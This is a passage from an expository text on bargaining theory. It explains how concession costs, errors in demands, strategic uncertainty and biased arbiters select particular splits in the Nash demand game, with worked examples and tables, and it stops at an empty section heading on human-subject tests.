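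Suppose both rates are 1 and the players are about to divide the pie 80:20. Player 2 could demand 50 instead, so that the demands exceed the pie by 30. Backing down would give her 20 − 30 = −10, which is worse than failure, so she is committed to her demand. Player 1 would get 50 − 30 = 20 by backing down, so he accepts, and she gets 50. The 80:20 division is therefore not an equilibrium.

This tactic fails against 60:40. To commit herself, player 2 would have to exceed the pie by more than 40, but player 1 accepts only if the excess is below 30. In general, a division with shares x₁ and x₂ is an equilibrium exactly when

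$$\frac{k_2}{1+k_1}\le\frac{x_2}{x_1}\le\frac{1+k_2}{k_1}.$$

The range narrows as the costs rise:

| Player 1's cost per point | Player 2's cost per point | Player 2's possible shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 47.6 to 52.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 to 75 |
| 10 | 20 | 64.5 to 67.7 |
| 100 | 200 | 66.4 to 66.8 |

When the costs become prohibitive, nobody can retreat and the game turns into the Nash demand game. The limit selects the equilibrium of that game in which the players' shares are proportional to their costs. If retreat is twice as costly for player 2 as for player 1, player 2 gets two thirds of the pie.

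With more general utilities and costs, the players' gains in utility are in the same ratio as their costs of making very small concessions. This is the proportional solution, which Ehud Kalai introduced in 1977. It matches the Nash solution only for particular costs. When each player's utility is their share of the pie, the Nash solution is 50:50, so the two solutions match only if the costs are equal. Now suppose player 1's utility is the square root of his fraction of the pie, while player 2's utility is still her fraction. The Nash solution gives him 33.3 percent. The proportional solution with equal costs gives him 38.2 percent, and the two would match only if his cost were about 0.87 times hers.

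An analyst who could choose the cost ratio freely could justify any split, just as with the weights in the generalised Nash solution. But one might at least estimate the ratio before the talks, for example from how many votes each leader would lose by giving way. The cost must also grow with the concession. A prohibitive fixed cost would stop both sides from retreating even when their demands exceeded the total only slightly, and every exact division would remain an equilibrium.

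One weakness of the model is that a single failed round ends the negotiation. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the players make new demands after a failure, though delay reduces the value of an agreement. He considers equilibria that the players would never jointly want to renegotiate. In these equilibria the players agree immediately, and as the costs rise the equilibria again select a proportional solution, with a ratio that depends on the players' patience as well as their costs. Caruana, Einav and Quint, in *Multilateral bargaining with concession costs*, let players revise their demands at a cost that increases towards a deadline, and also obtain a single outcome with immediate agreement.

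### What the two-action stage gains and assumes

If the noisy signals arrive after the players have made incompatible demands, players can demand any share of the pie and still have only two actions when the signals arrive, which are to stick to the demand or withdraw it. This timing also gives a natural reason for dominance regions, because a player whose cost of withdrawing exceeds the share left by the other's demand will stick whatever the other does. An analyst therefore doesn't need to invent a remote state in which outsiders reward toughness.

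Carlsson and van Damme's theorem doesn't apply automatically, however, because the players' own demands create the second-stage game. For any positive amount of noise, some clashes between nearly equal demands remain unresolved. Chassang's general result for games that arise from earlier decisions doesn't cover this game either, so Dutta had to prove separately that the unresolved clashes don't affect the first-stage demands.

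He also argues that Weinstein and Yildiz's criticism of refinements doesn't apply, because the uncertainty about costs is a real feature of the negotiation and not a small change to a game with known payoffs. This is a fair defence of the first stage, but after a clash the players know the cost almost exactly, and the selection still depends on their errors having the assumed form.

The most demanding assumption is that the players are uncertain about the costs of withdrawing a demand when they make their demands, but soon afterwards each knows the other's cost almost as well as their own. In a public dispute between two governments, polls and rallies can reveal these costs. In a private sale, a manager may be the only one who knows what her board would do if she gave way. This is closer to Crawford's model, where the talks can fail.

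## Solving the demand game with errors in the demands

The Nash demand game has many equilibria because agreement is all or nothing. If the demands total even 100.01 instead of 100, both players get nothing. Nash proposed smoothing this cutoff, so that the probability of agreement falls continuously as the total rises. He then made the fall increasingly steep and asked which equilibria would remain.

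### From smoothing to the Nash solution

Write p(T) for the probability of agreement when the demands x₁ and x₂ add up to T. Player 1's average payoff is x₁p(T). If he asks for slightly more, he gets more from an agreement but makes one less likely. At his best demand the two effects cancel, and the same holds for player 2:

$$p(T)+x_1\,p'(T)=0,\qquad p(T)+x_2\,p'(T)=0.$$

p′(T), the rate at which the probability changes with the total, is negative. Both equations contain the same p and p′, so x₁ and x₂ must be equal.

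Suppose player 1 asks for 60, player 2 asks for 40, and agreement is almost certain, but raising either demand by one point would lower the chance of agreement by 2 percentage points. Player 1 would gain about 1 from asking for another point but lose 2 percent of 60, or 1.2, so he should ask for less. Player 2 would also gain about 1 but lose only 0.8, so she should ask for more. Rasmusen gives the same intuition for a related model in which players choose how tough to be. The player with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

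The argument also works when the players' utilities are not simply their shares. If the utilities are u₁(x₁) and u₂(x₂), the two conditions become

$$\frac{u_1'(x_1)}{u_1(x_1)}=-\frac{p'(T)}{p(T)}=\frac{u_2'(x_2)}{u_2(x_2)}.$$

Maximising the Nash product u₁(x₁)u₂(x₂) along the line x₁ + x₂ = 100 requires u₁′(x₁)/u₁(x₁) = u₂′(x₂)/u₂(x₂), the same equality that holds in equilibrium when the demands have errors. If player 1's utility is the square root of his share and player 2's is her share, the equality becomes 1/(2x₁) = 1/x₂, so player 1 gets a third of the total, as in the Nash solution.

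Nash argued this informally. Van Damme turned it into a theorem in a 1987 book, and Duman and Trockel restate his version. Let h(x₁, x₂) be the probability of agreement when the players demand x₁ and x₂, with payoffs scaled so that the most either player could get is 1. For each small number ε, van Damme allows any continuous h that is positive everywhere and equals 1 for compatible demands, provided that both h and x₁x₂h are below ε for demands more than ε from being compatible. The condition on x₁x₂h stops the players from gambling on enormous demands. Without it, a player might demand a hundred times the pie with a 1 percent chance of success, which would be worth as much on average as the whole pie for certain.

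Van Damme calls an equilibrium of the original game H-essential if the smoothed games have equilibria that approach it however the smoothing shrinks to zero within this class. The Nash solution is H-essential. The pair of demands that maximises x₁x₂h is an equilibrium of the smoothed game, because with x₂ fixed, x₂ is only a constant factor, so player 1 can't increase x₁h by changing his demand. The same is true of player 2. As the smoothing shrinks to zero, this pair has to approach the compatible pair with the largest product, which is the Nash solution.

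No other division passes, because van Damme found a smoothing that leaves only one equilibrium. With the pie of 100, its probability of agreement for totals above 100 is

$$p(T)=e^{-(T/100-1)^2/\varepsilon}.$$

When ε is 0.1, each player asks for about 54.6 and they agree 92 percent of the time. When ε is 0.01, each asks for about 50.5 and they agree 99 percent of the time. (Duman and Trockel show that other families of smoothings single out unequal splits in the same way.)

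### Smoothings that leave other splits in place

Van Damme's test requires an equilibrium to survive every smoothing in the class. A single smoothing may leave many equilibria. Suppose the players think the pie is equally likely to be any size from 95 to 105. Demands that total 95 are sure to fit, and each further point lowers the probability of agreement by 10 percentage points. If one player asks for 30 and the other for 65, the first would gain about 1 by asking for another point but lose 3, which is 10 percent of 30. The second would lose even more by doing the same. These demands are therefore an equilibrium, and so is every other division of the 95 that gives each player at least 10. If the range narrows to between 99 and 101, a division of 99 only has to give each player at least 2, so even more divisions are equilibria.

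The problem comes from the corner at 95, where the probability suddenly starts to fall. The corner disappears if the players' beliefs about the pie instead follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. Each player then demands about 45.9, and the talks fail about 5 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, each demands about 49.3.

In *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) avoid corners by assuming that the probability of agreement is differentiable. They also assume that incompatible demands never succeed and that, for any given probability, the set of demand pairs that succeed with at least that probability is convex. Every smoothed game then has an equilibrium in which agreement is possible. All such equilibria converge to the Nash solution as the smoothing vanishes, which happens as the region of certain agreement grows to fill the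 feasible set.

Their proof again uses the first-order conditions. At an equilibrium where agreement is possible, these conditions and convexity imply that the players' demands have the largest Nash product among all pairs with at least the same chance of success, including every pair that is certain to succeed. Suppose that all totals up to 98 are certain to succeed. The equilibrium demands must then have a product of at least 49 × 49 = 2401. They must also total no more than 100, so neither player can ask for less than about 40. As the totals that are certain to succeed extend closer to 100, the product must approach 2500, which only 50:50 achieves.

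Equilibria in which agreement is impossible survive this kind of smoothing. If both players demand far more than the whole pie, neither can create any chance of agreement by lowering their own demand, as long as it stays positive. Van Damme's class avoids this by giving every pair of demands some chance of success, however small.

### Why would the line be blurred?

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to smoothing in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. In a passage that Duman and Trockel quote, they call Nash's argument ingenious and mathematically sound, but "fail to see why it is relevant." The players in the original game know exactly which demands are compatible. If an analyst blurs the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands only to get a single answer, real bargainers have no reason to behave as if it were blurred.

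Uncertainty about the size of the pie answers the objection in some cases. For example, two departments may have to submit budget requests before either knows the total budget. But two heirs dividing a bank balance can look it up, so their game has as many equilibria as before.

Carlsson's 1991 paper, *A Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, allows for uncertainty even when everyone knows the size of the pie, because the players may not carry out their plans exactly. As Van Essen (2014) describes the model in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single object. The seller chooses an ask and the buyer chooses a bid, and a random error then changes each. The errors are independent and can't exceed fixed limits, which may differ between the two sides. Trade takes place if the realised bid is at least as high as the realised ask. The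 price is a weighted average of the two, and the weights can themselves favour one side. Carlsson claims that the game has an equilibrium that approaches the Nash solution as the errors go to zero.

Nearly every division remains an equilibrium under the rare trembles considered earlier. A player who means to ask for 40 still asks for exactly 40 most of the time, so if the other player asks for 61 instead of 60, they usually fail to agree. Carlsson's errors affect every demand, and no single amount has a positive probability, so a slightly higher demand makes agreement only slightly less likely.

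The errors must also be at least partly separate. If an intermediary misreports both prices by the same amount, the errors cancel when the intermediary compares the bid with the ask, so the line between success and failure stays sharp and the old equilibria remain. In a global game, by contrast, a shock that moves both players' payoffs together is essential.

Another common way to model mistakes is the logit rule, under which a player may choose any demand but more often chooses those with higher expected payoffs. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2000) proves that the demand game has an equilibrium of this kind, and that it is unique if the errors are large enough. This result does not support the selection argument, which requires a single equilibrium when the errors are small.

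Players who never make errors may still be unsure what the other will demand. In *Robustness to strategic uncertainty*, Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010) assume that each player believes the other's demand is its equilibrium value plus noise, and then shrink the noise to zero. If the two players are equally uncertain, only the 50:50 split remains. With normal noise and a standard deviation of 10, both ask for about 44.1. Each thinks there is about a 12 percent chance that the talks will fail, but they never do, because both players make the demands they planned. Almost 12 points of the pie go unclaimed. With a standard deviation of 1, both ask for about 48.8.

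*Robustness to strategic uncertainty in the Nash demand game*, by Argenton, Andersson and Weibull, extends the conclusion to the Nash solution in general. Their explanation fits one-off negotiations between strangers, where each side has good reason to doubt its forecast of the other. It is harder to apply to parties who have reached the same division many times. It also gives equal shares only if the two sides' doubts are alike.

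### Van Essen's criticism of Carlsson

Van Essen argues in a working paper that the mathematics behind Carlsson's claim is faulty. Carlsson writes the seller's average payoff as a single double integral over all realised bids and asks, weighted by their probability densities, and then differentiates it to find the best ask. Van Essen objects that the errors are bounded, so the range of possible asks moves whenever the seller changes his intended ask. Trade may be certain, possible or impossible, depending on how far apart the intended bid and ask are, and the payoff takes a different form in each case. Carlsson also omits the extra terms that the derivative needs because the limits of integration move. Most of the analysis in Carlsson's paper uses these expressions, so Van Essen advises readers to be sceptical of all its results, including the convergence to the Nash solution.

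Van Essen's objection to the payoff formula seems too strong. If we take each density to be zero outside its bounds, the single integral gives the correct average in every case. He accepts that the notation is not wrong and objects only that it hides the limits of integration.

The objection to the derivative is better, but how much it matters depends on the distribution of the errors. The extra terms are zero, and the formula is correct, if a density falls continuously to zero at its bounds, but the terms matter a great deal if it jumps there. The simplest example is uniform errors, whose density is flat between the bounds. The derivative that Van Essen attributes to Carlsson depends only on the slope of the seller's density, so it would be zero for every ask. But if trade is certain and the price depends at least partly on the ask, raising the ask slightly must raise the seller's payoff.

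The criticism therefore shows that the published derivative fails for some bounded errors. It doesn't show that the convergence result is false, even for those errors. Testing that result requires solving a model of this kind with the correct payoffs, which Van Essen does for uniform errors.

### The model with uniform errors

In Van Essen's model, the object is worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. The seller chooses an ask s and the buyer chooses a bid b. An intermediary reports each of them with an error that is equally likely to take any value from −z to z. If the reported bid is at least as high as the reported ask, the buyer pays her reported bid, the seller receives his reported ask, and neither side gets the difference. Van Essen has online markets in mind, where traders don't know the exact rounding rules or the software's bugs.

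If the bid exceeds the ask by more than 2z, trade is certain and the seller could safely ask for more, so in equilibrium the gap is smaller than 2z. Suppose the bid is still above the ask, s, and the seller considers raising s slightly. The range of asks that the intermediary might report then shifts up, losing a small interval near s − z and gaining an equally likely one near s + z.

A reported ask at the bottom of the range always leads to trade and earns the seller s − z. One at the top earns s + z, but leads to trade only with probability (b − s)/2z. At the seller's best ask, the two must be worth the same on average. The buyer faces the same choice when she considers lowering her bid, with 100 − b in place of s:

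$$(s+z)\,\frac{b-s}{2z}=s-z,\qquad (100-b+z)\,\frac{b-s}{2z}=100-b-z.$$

Both equations contain the same probability of trade, (b − s)/2z. The seller's equation sets it equal to (s − z)/(s + z), which rises with s, and the buyer's sets it equal to the same expression with 100 − b. So s must equal 100 − b, which means that the two sides aim for equal shares. Substituting this into the seller's equation gives

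$$s=25-z+\sqrt{625+2z^2},\qquad b=100-s,$$

for errors of less than 50. If z is 10, the seller asks for 15 + √825, or about 43.7, and the buyer bids about 56.3. The deal fails if the errors close the gap of 12.6 between them, which happens with probability (20 − 12.6)²/800, or about 7 percent.

| Largest error | Seller's ask | Buyer's bid | Deals that fail | Average payoff of each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
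| 20 | 42.7 | 57.3 | 20% | 31.7 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 6.9% | 40.2 |
| 5 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 1.9% | 45.0 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 0.08% | 49.0 |

Both sides give up some of the pie to make a deal more likely. When errors can be as large as 10, they lose about 6.9 of the 100 on average to failed deals and another 12.7 to the gap between the reported bid and ask. They would do much worse if both named a price of 50, because with no safety margin half of all deals would fail. Van Essen proves in general that the buyer's bid lies between 50 and 50 + z, so both prices approach 50 as the errors shrink to zero.

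The solution changes when the maximum error, z, is 50 or more. The seller then asks for z and the buyer bids 100 − z, so neither can lose money on a trade. With z = 60, the seller asks for 60, the buyer bids 40, and about 65 percent of deals fail.

### How the best replies lead to the middle

The equations above assume that both sides are already playing their best replies. To show that no other equilibrium with trade exists, Van Essen studies how each side's best price changes with the other's. For bids above z, solving the seller's equation for s gives his best ask:

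$$s=\tfrac12\left[b-3z+\sqrt{(b-z)^2+16z^2}\right].$$

When the bid rises by 1, this ask rises by between one half and 1. The buyer's best bid responds to the ask in the same way. If there were two equilibria with trade, their asks would differ by less than their bids, and their bids by less than their asks. That is impossible, so there is only one equilibrium with trade.

Suppose z is 10 and the buyer starts with a bid of 70. The seller's best reply is to ask for about 56.1. The buyer's best reply is then to bid 66.8, the seller's is to ask for 53.1, and the buyer's is to bid 64.4. The replies continue towards the equilibrium, where the bid is 56.3 and the ask is 43.7. Without errors, a seller who expected a bid of 70 would ask for 70, the buyer would have no reason to change her bid, and the price would stay at 70.

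As the errors shrink, the equilibrium moves closer to 50, but players who expect another price have very little reason to move towards it. If z is 1 and the buyer bids 70, the seller's best ask is about 68.1, and the buyer's best reply to that ask is to lower her bid to about 69.93. This raises her average payoff by about 0.02 out of 100. A buyer who ignored gains that small could keep bidding 70 for a long time.

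### Equilibria without trade

The equilibrium with trade is unique, but the game also has many equilibria in which trade is impossible. By Van Essen's theorem, these are all the pairs in which the seller asks for at least 100 + z and the buyer bids −z or less. With errors of up to 10, for example, the seller might ask for 110 while the buyer bids −10, meaning she wants to be paid to take the object. The reported ask is then never below 100, and the reported bid is never above 0. The buyer could make trade possible by bidding more, but only at prices that leave her with nothing or a loss. The seller could also make it possible by asking for less, but only at a price of zero or less.

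As the errors vanish, some of these pairs approach an ask of 100 and a bid of 0. This is the equilibrium of the original demand game in which both players claim the whole pie, so errors in the demands don't rule out disagreement. They select 50:50 only if the analyst has another reason to expect that trade is possible.

A simple rule can provide that reason. Suppose the intermediary rejects intended asks above 100 and intended bids below 0, but errors can still push the reported prices outside this range. If the buyer bids 0 and z is 10, her reported bid can be as high as 10. The seller can then ask for 10, which leads to trade one time in eight and earns him about 0.4 on average, whereas asking for 100 earns him nothing. Whatever the buyer bids within the limits, some ask gives the seller a positive average payoff, so the equilibria without trade disappear.

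Andersson and colleagues also restrict demands to between zero and the whole pie. Each player always puts some probability on the other asking for little enough to make a deal possible. Demanding the whole pie would earn almost nothing even then, so both players demand less, and the equilibrium in which both demand the whole pie disappears.

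## How the form of the noise moves the selected split

Small errors in the demands lead to a 50:50 split in Van Essen's model because both sides face the same risk of breakdown and each keeps all of any extra point it wins. If either feature changes, vanishing noise can still select a single split, but that split may be very unequal.

### The shape and size of the errors

Suppose that errors disturb both demands, that the talks succeed if the disturbed demands fit into the pie of 100, and that each player then receives their planned demand. Only the sum of the errors affects the outcome, so the probability of agreement depends only on the total of the planned demands, as in Nash's smoothing. The players therefore make equal demands whatever the shape of the error distribution, as long as that probability is smooth. The shape only determines how much they leave unclaimed for safety. If the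 sum of the errors follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 5, each player asks for about 46.2, compared with 45.9 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

It doesn't matter who makes the errors either. If player 1's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 4 and player 2's with a standard deviation of 3, their sum has a standard deviation of 5, so both players again ask for 45.9. They would ask for the same amount if player 1 made all the errors, with a standard deviation of 5, because asking for another point puts the agreement at the same risk whichever player does it.

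The source of the errors does matter a little if the players receive their disturbed demands instead of their planned ones. Suppose player 1 makes all the errors, with a standard deviation of 5. Player 2 then asks for exactly 50 and averages about 47.7, while player 1 plans to ask for only 41.5 and averages about 39.2. The demands differ because both players must have equal amounts at stake in the deals that only just succeed. In such a deal the disturbed demands use up the whole pie, so player 2's 50 leaves 50 for player 1, whose error has added about 8.5 to his planned demand. With a standard deviation of 0.5, player 1 plans to ask for 48.6, and the gap between the two players' demands disappears as the errors shrink to zero.

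This is an advantage over noise in the payoff signals, where the shape of the errors can determine which outcome is selected when players have more than two actions. The probability of agreement must still be smooth, since a sharp corner leaves many splits possible. Independent errors on both sides help because their sum has no corner of that kind, even if each error is uniform. Ken Binmore sketched a model with unbounded errors in 1987, and Van Essen reports his conclusion that equilibria are likely to approach the Nash solution unless the distributions are "pathological."

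### Who gets the unclaimed surplus

When a buyer bids more than a seller asks, part of the surplus is left unclaimed. Van Essen's own model wastes it. Carlsson (1991), in *A bargaining model where parties make errors*, instead let the two sides trade at a weighted average of the reported prices. With a weight of λ on the buyer's bid, as Van Essen restates the rule, the price is

$$\lambda\times\text{bid}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{ask}.$$

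Suppose that λ is 0.25 and the object is again worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If the seller raises his ask by one point, the price in every completed trade rises by 0.75. If the buyer lowers her bid by one point, the price falls by 0.25. But either change makes the same additional trades fail.

Let p be the probability of trade, and let r be the amount by which it falls when the gap between bid and ask shrinks by one point. The trades at risk are those in which the reported bid only just reaches the reported ask. In such a trade the bid, the ask and the price are all equal, whatever the weights. If m is the average price in these marginal trades, the seller loses m and the buyer loses 100 − m when one of them fails. At the best ask and the best bid, gains and losses balance:

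$$(1-\lambda)\,p=m\,r,\qquad \lambda\,p=(100-m)\,r.$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives m = 100(1 − λ), which is 75 in the example. As the errors shrink, all the reported prices move close to m, so the seller gets 75 and the buyer 25. If the players' utilities are not simply their shares, the same reasoning gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{u_S'(P)}{u_S(P)}=\lambda\,\frac{u_B'(100-P)}{u_B(100-P)}$$

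for the limiting price P, where u_S and u_B are the utilities of the seller and the buyer. This is the condition for a generalised Nash solution in which the seller's weight is 1 − λ and the buyer's is λ.

The price is the ask plus a quarter of the gap between the bid and the ask, so the buyer gets three quarters of that gap, yet she ends up with only a quarter of the pie. Because she gets most of the gap anyway, she has little reason to bid low. She bids high, and the seller can ask for more. In the extreme case where the ask alone sets the price, a higher bid doesn't raise what she pays, so she bids close to 100 and the seller takes nearly everything.

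In *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, Anbarci, Rong and Roy also report that Carlsson's equilibrium converges to one of the generalised Nash solutions and that, counter-intuitively, the player entitled to more of the remainder gets the lower payoff. Van Essen's summary mentions only convergence to the Nash solution. When payoffs equal shares, that is correct if the weights are equal, but not if λ is 0.25.

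The derivation above shows where any equilibrium with trade must lie if the average payoffs are smooth, and it doesn't use the formula for the derivative that Van Essen disputes. For independent uniform errors, we can also check that such an equilibrium exists. When the errors can be as large as 10 and λ is 0.25, the seller asks for about 67.0 and the buyer bids about 83.0. The average price is 70.9, and 1.9 percent of deals fail. When the errors can't exceed 1, the average price is 74.5. We still need Carlsson's disputed analysis to claim that such an equilibrium exists for all the bounded errors and concave utilities that he allowed.

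The price rule also affects how much the players lose. With errors of up to 10, their combined payoff averages about 98 under the weighted price and about 80 when each receives its own reported price. The loss is smaller under the weighted price partly because the gap between the reported prices is not wasted and partly because each side gains less by narrowing it.

### When one side is less sure of the other

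In the models so far, both players calculate the same probability of agreement. In *Robustness to strategic uncertainty*, each player is uncertain about the other's demand, and the two probabilities can differ. The selected split is 50:50 if the players are equally uncertain, but it can be any split otherwise.

Let g be the part of the pie that the two planned demands leave unclaimed. Player 1 thinks the talks will succeed with probability F₁(g), the chance that player 2 asks for at most g more than she plans to. Let f₁(g) be the rate at which this chance rises with g, and define F₂ and f₂ in the same way for player 2's view of player 1. When the doubts are small, the best demands satisfy

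$$x_1=\frac{F_1(g)}{f_1(g)},\qquad x_2=\frac{F_2(g)}{f_2(g)}.$$

A player therefore asks for less if asking for one more point seems to carry a greater risk of failure. The players share the same g but can judge that risk very differently.

Suppose both players' doubts are normal and player 1's standard deviation is always three times player 2's. The equilibrium demands are then:

| Player 1's standard deviation | Player 2's standard deviation | Player 1's demand | Player 2's demand |
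|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 46.1 | 42.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 22.1 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.1 | 88.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 98.4 |

In the third row, the players leave about 2.7 of the pie unclaimed. Player 2 puts the risk of failure at only about 0.4 percent. Player 1, who is three times as uncertain, puts it at about 19 percent even though he asks for only 9. He would rather not take more risk, while she can ask for nearly everything at little risk. In the limit, the player who is less uncertain about the other gets the whole pie.

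The advantage holds only when the doubts are small. The first row has the same standard deviations, relative to the pie, as an example in the paper, and there the less certain player asks for slightly more. With a standard deviation of 30, asking for one more point hardly changes his chances of agreement, so he gains little from caution. An analyst who applied the limiting result to two poorly informed negotiators could therefore be wrong about which one asks for more.

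The limit also depends on the shape of the doubts, unlike with actual errors. As the doubts shrink, g becomes large relative to them, so only the far tails of the two distributions matter. Normal tails fall so fast that a threefold difference in spread makes the narrower distribution's tail negligible next to the wider one's, which settles the limit. If the doubts followed Cauchy distributions, whose tails are heavier than the paper allows, the same threefold difference would give a limit of 25:75.

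Even a difference in the average forecast can move the limit. The paper doesn't require a player's forecast to equal the other's planned demand on average, so one player may suspect that the other tends to ask for more than planned. If both players' doubts follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the limit is 50:50. When the distribution has a scale of 0.1, shifting player 2's forecast of player 1's demand up by 0.04 of a point leads player 1 to ask for about 59.6 and player 2 for about 39.7. If the shift shrinks in proportion to the doubts, the limit is 60:40, so player 2 gets ten points less even though her suspicion vanishes in the limit.

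*Robustness to strategic uncertainty* uses shifts of this kind to prove that as each side's doubt about the other's demand vanishes, any exact division can be the limit, depending on the form of those doubts. To predict a particular split, an analyst would need evidence of how well each side can forecast the other. A firm that has studied a union's internal votes may be better placed than a union that knows nothing about the firm's board. But the calculation requires the probability of rare surprises, which an analyst can't estimate from a short record of past talks.

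### Smoothing that treats the players differently

In van Damme's version of Nash's smoothing, both players multiply their demands by the same probability of agreement, h. Duman and Trockel observe that earlier formal treatments all built symmetry into the perturbed games in this way, and that nobody had checked whether other divisions would be stable under similar perturbations. In their preliminary 2020 paper, they fix a number α between 0 and 1 and change the payoffs to

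$$x_1\,h^{1/(2\alpha)},\qquad x_2\,h^{1/(2(1-\alpha))}.$$

When α is one half, both exponents are 1 and the game is van Damme's. For any other α, they prove that the generalised Nash solution with weight α for player 1 passes van Damme's test under the new payoffs. As in van Damme's case, one family of smoothings leaves no other equilibrium. Each efficient division that gives both players something is stable in this sense for exactly one α.

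The proof adapts the argument for the Nash solution. Raising player 1's payoff to the power 2α turns it into x₁^{2α}h, and doesn't change which demand is best for him. The same step turns player 2's payoff into x₂^{2(1−α)}h. Any pair of demands that maximises

$$x_1^{2\alpha}\,x_2^{2(1-\alpha)}\,h$$

is therefore an equilibrium, for the same reason as in van Damme's proof, and as the smoothing vanishes it moves to the generalised Nash solution.

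If α is one third, player 1's payoff is x₁h^{1.5} and player 2's is x₂h^{0.75}. A small drop in h then reduces player 1's payoff by twice as large a percentage as player 2's. For neither player to want to change their demand, an extra point must also be worth twice as much to player 1 in percentage terms, so his demand must be half of player 2's. With the smoothing that van Damme used to single out 50:50, and ε again equal to 0.01, the players demand about 33.7 and 67.3. The split approaches 33:67 as ε goes to zero.

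Duman and Trockel conclude that the symmetric Nash solution is no more stable than the asymmetric ones, and that it differs from them structurally only in being symmetric. The mathematics supports this for the demand game, because the same kind of proof works for every α. But it doesn't follow that every α describes an equally plausible kind of noise.

If h is the probability that the demands are compatible, a player who maximises an average payoff multiplies the demand by h, not by h^{1.5}. In the example with ε equal to 0.01, player 1 behaves as if the probability of agreement were 98.5 percent, and player 2 as if it were 99.3 percent. Both players face the same event, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong. If we interpret the gap as player 1 being more pessimistic, the unequal split comes from the difference in beliefs, as it did with unequal strategic uncertainty.

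The exponents would make sense in some situations. Suppose a regulator approves the deal with probability h^{0.75}. Player 1 also needs the consent of his own board to receive his share, and the board consents independently with the same probability. Player 2 receives her share whatever his board decides. Player 1's chance of receiving his share is then h^{1.5} and player 2's is h^{0.75}. Both are actual probabilities, and player 1 gets less because he needs one more approval.

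A second interpretation gives both players the same probability h but different attitudes to risk. Raising player 1's payoff to the power 2/3 and player 2's to the power 4/3 doesn't change their best demands. The case with α equal to one third therefore has the same equilibria as a game with a common h in which player 1 has utility x₁^{2/3} and is risk-averse, while player 2 has utility x₂^{4/3} and is risk-seeking. The ordinary Nash solution for those utilities is also 33:67. The demands alone don't show whether the players differ in their exposure to the noise or in their taste for risk, so an analyst should look for separate evidence before choosing α.

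### An arbiter who may be biased

The weights of a generalised Nash solution can also come from what happens after the players make incompatible demands. In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, an arbiter then imposes one of the two demands with probability p, leaving the rest of the pie to the other player. Otherwise, the talks break down and both players get nothing. The probability p falls as the demands move further apart.

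The arbiter must choose one side's offer without altering it. This procedure, called final-offer arbitration, is common in labour disputes. The arbiter may favour one party, but the players don't know which. Both believe the arbiter will choose player 1's demand with probability q.

For incompatible demands x₁ and x₂, player 1's average payoff from the pie of 100 is

$$p\,[\,q\,x_1+(1-q)(100-x_2)\,].$$

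Asking for one more point benefits player 1 only if the arbiter picks his demand, so his gain is pq. It also makes breakdown more likely, and in a breakdown he loses his whole expected settlement, the amount in the square brackets. Player 2 gains p(1 − q) and risks her own expected settlement. One more point from either player lowers p by the same amount, so the expected settlements must be in the ratio of q to 1 − q. Since they add up to 100, player 1 expects exactly 100q from the arbiter.

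As with the weighted price, a player's share is proportional to the fraction of an extra point demanded that the player keeps when the deal goes through. A seller keeps 0.75 of a point if the ask has weight 0.75, and player 1 keeps 0.6 of a point on average if the arbiter favours him with probability 0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, the chance of arbitration is (1 − d²)ⁿ, where d is the excess of the demands as a fraction of the pie. This chance falls faster as d grows when n is larger. If q is one half, each player asks for about 55.0 when n is 5 and about 50.5 when n is 50. If q is 0.6 and n is 5, they ask for about 64.0 and 45.9. The arbiter then settles the dispute about 95 percent of the time and gives player 1 an average of 60. If q is still 0.6 but n is 50, the demands are 60.4 and 40.6.

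Anbarci and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As arbitration becomes very unlikely for any fixed pair of incompatible demands, every equilibrium approaches the generalised Nash solution with weight q. The demands remain incompatible, but the gap between them shrinks so quickly that the probability of arbitration in equilibrium rises to one. Under similar conditions, if a failed round leads to new demands instead of a final breakdown, the stationary equilibria have the same limit for any degree of patience.

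The theorem needs p to fall slowly at first as the demands move apart. In another example, which looks just as reasonable, the chance of arbitration depends on how much the two players have already conceded to each other. For the pie of 100 it is

$$2\left(1-\frac{x_1}{100}\right)\left(1-\frac{x_2}{100}\right)$$

when the demands clash. If player 1 asks for 61 against a demand of 40, this is about 47 percent, whereas asking for 60 would have given him an agreement for certain. The sudden drop restores the sharp line of the original demand game, and every exact division is again an equilibrium. A second requirement is that p falls fast enough near the most extreme demands, since otherwise both players might claim the whole pie and wait for the arbiter.

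The fixed q is the model's least realistic assumption about arbitration. Anbarci and colleagues cite Orley Ashenfelter's finding that employers won only about a third of final-offer decisions in New Jersey. If both sides treated this as the arbiter's bias, the model would give the employer a third of the surplus. But employers might have lost more often because they made less reasonable offers. A real arbiter can reward a moderate demand by choosing it, whereas in the model a demand of 51 is as likely to be chosen as one of 90. Only the fear of a breakdown makes the model's players moderate their demands. The model therefore fits best where the arbiter's identity or sympathies matter more than the offers themselves.

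The table below gives the splits that remain as the noise vanishes, for a pie of 100 and payoffs equal to shares. In the rows about trade, player 1 is the seller.

| Assumption | Selected split | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform errors, each side receives its own reported price | 50:50 | Van Essen |
| Price with a weight of 0.25 on the buyer's bid | 75:25 | Direct calculation for uniform errors; Carlsson's general claim as reported by Anbarci and colleagues |
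| Equal doubts about the other's demand | 50:50 | *Robustness to strategic uncertainty* |
| Normal doubts, player 1's three times as large | 0:100 | *Robustness to strategic uncertainty* |
| Payoffs distorted with α equal to one third | 33:67 | Duman and Trockel |
| Arbiter favours player 1 with probability 0.6, chance of arbitration falls smoothly | 60:40 | Anbarci and colleagues |
| Arbiter equally likely to favour either side, chance of arbitration drops suddenly | Any exact division | Anbarci and colleagues |

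## Tests of the predictions with human subjects

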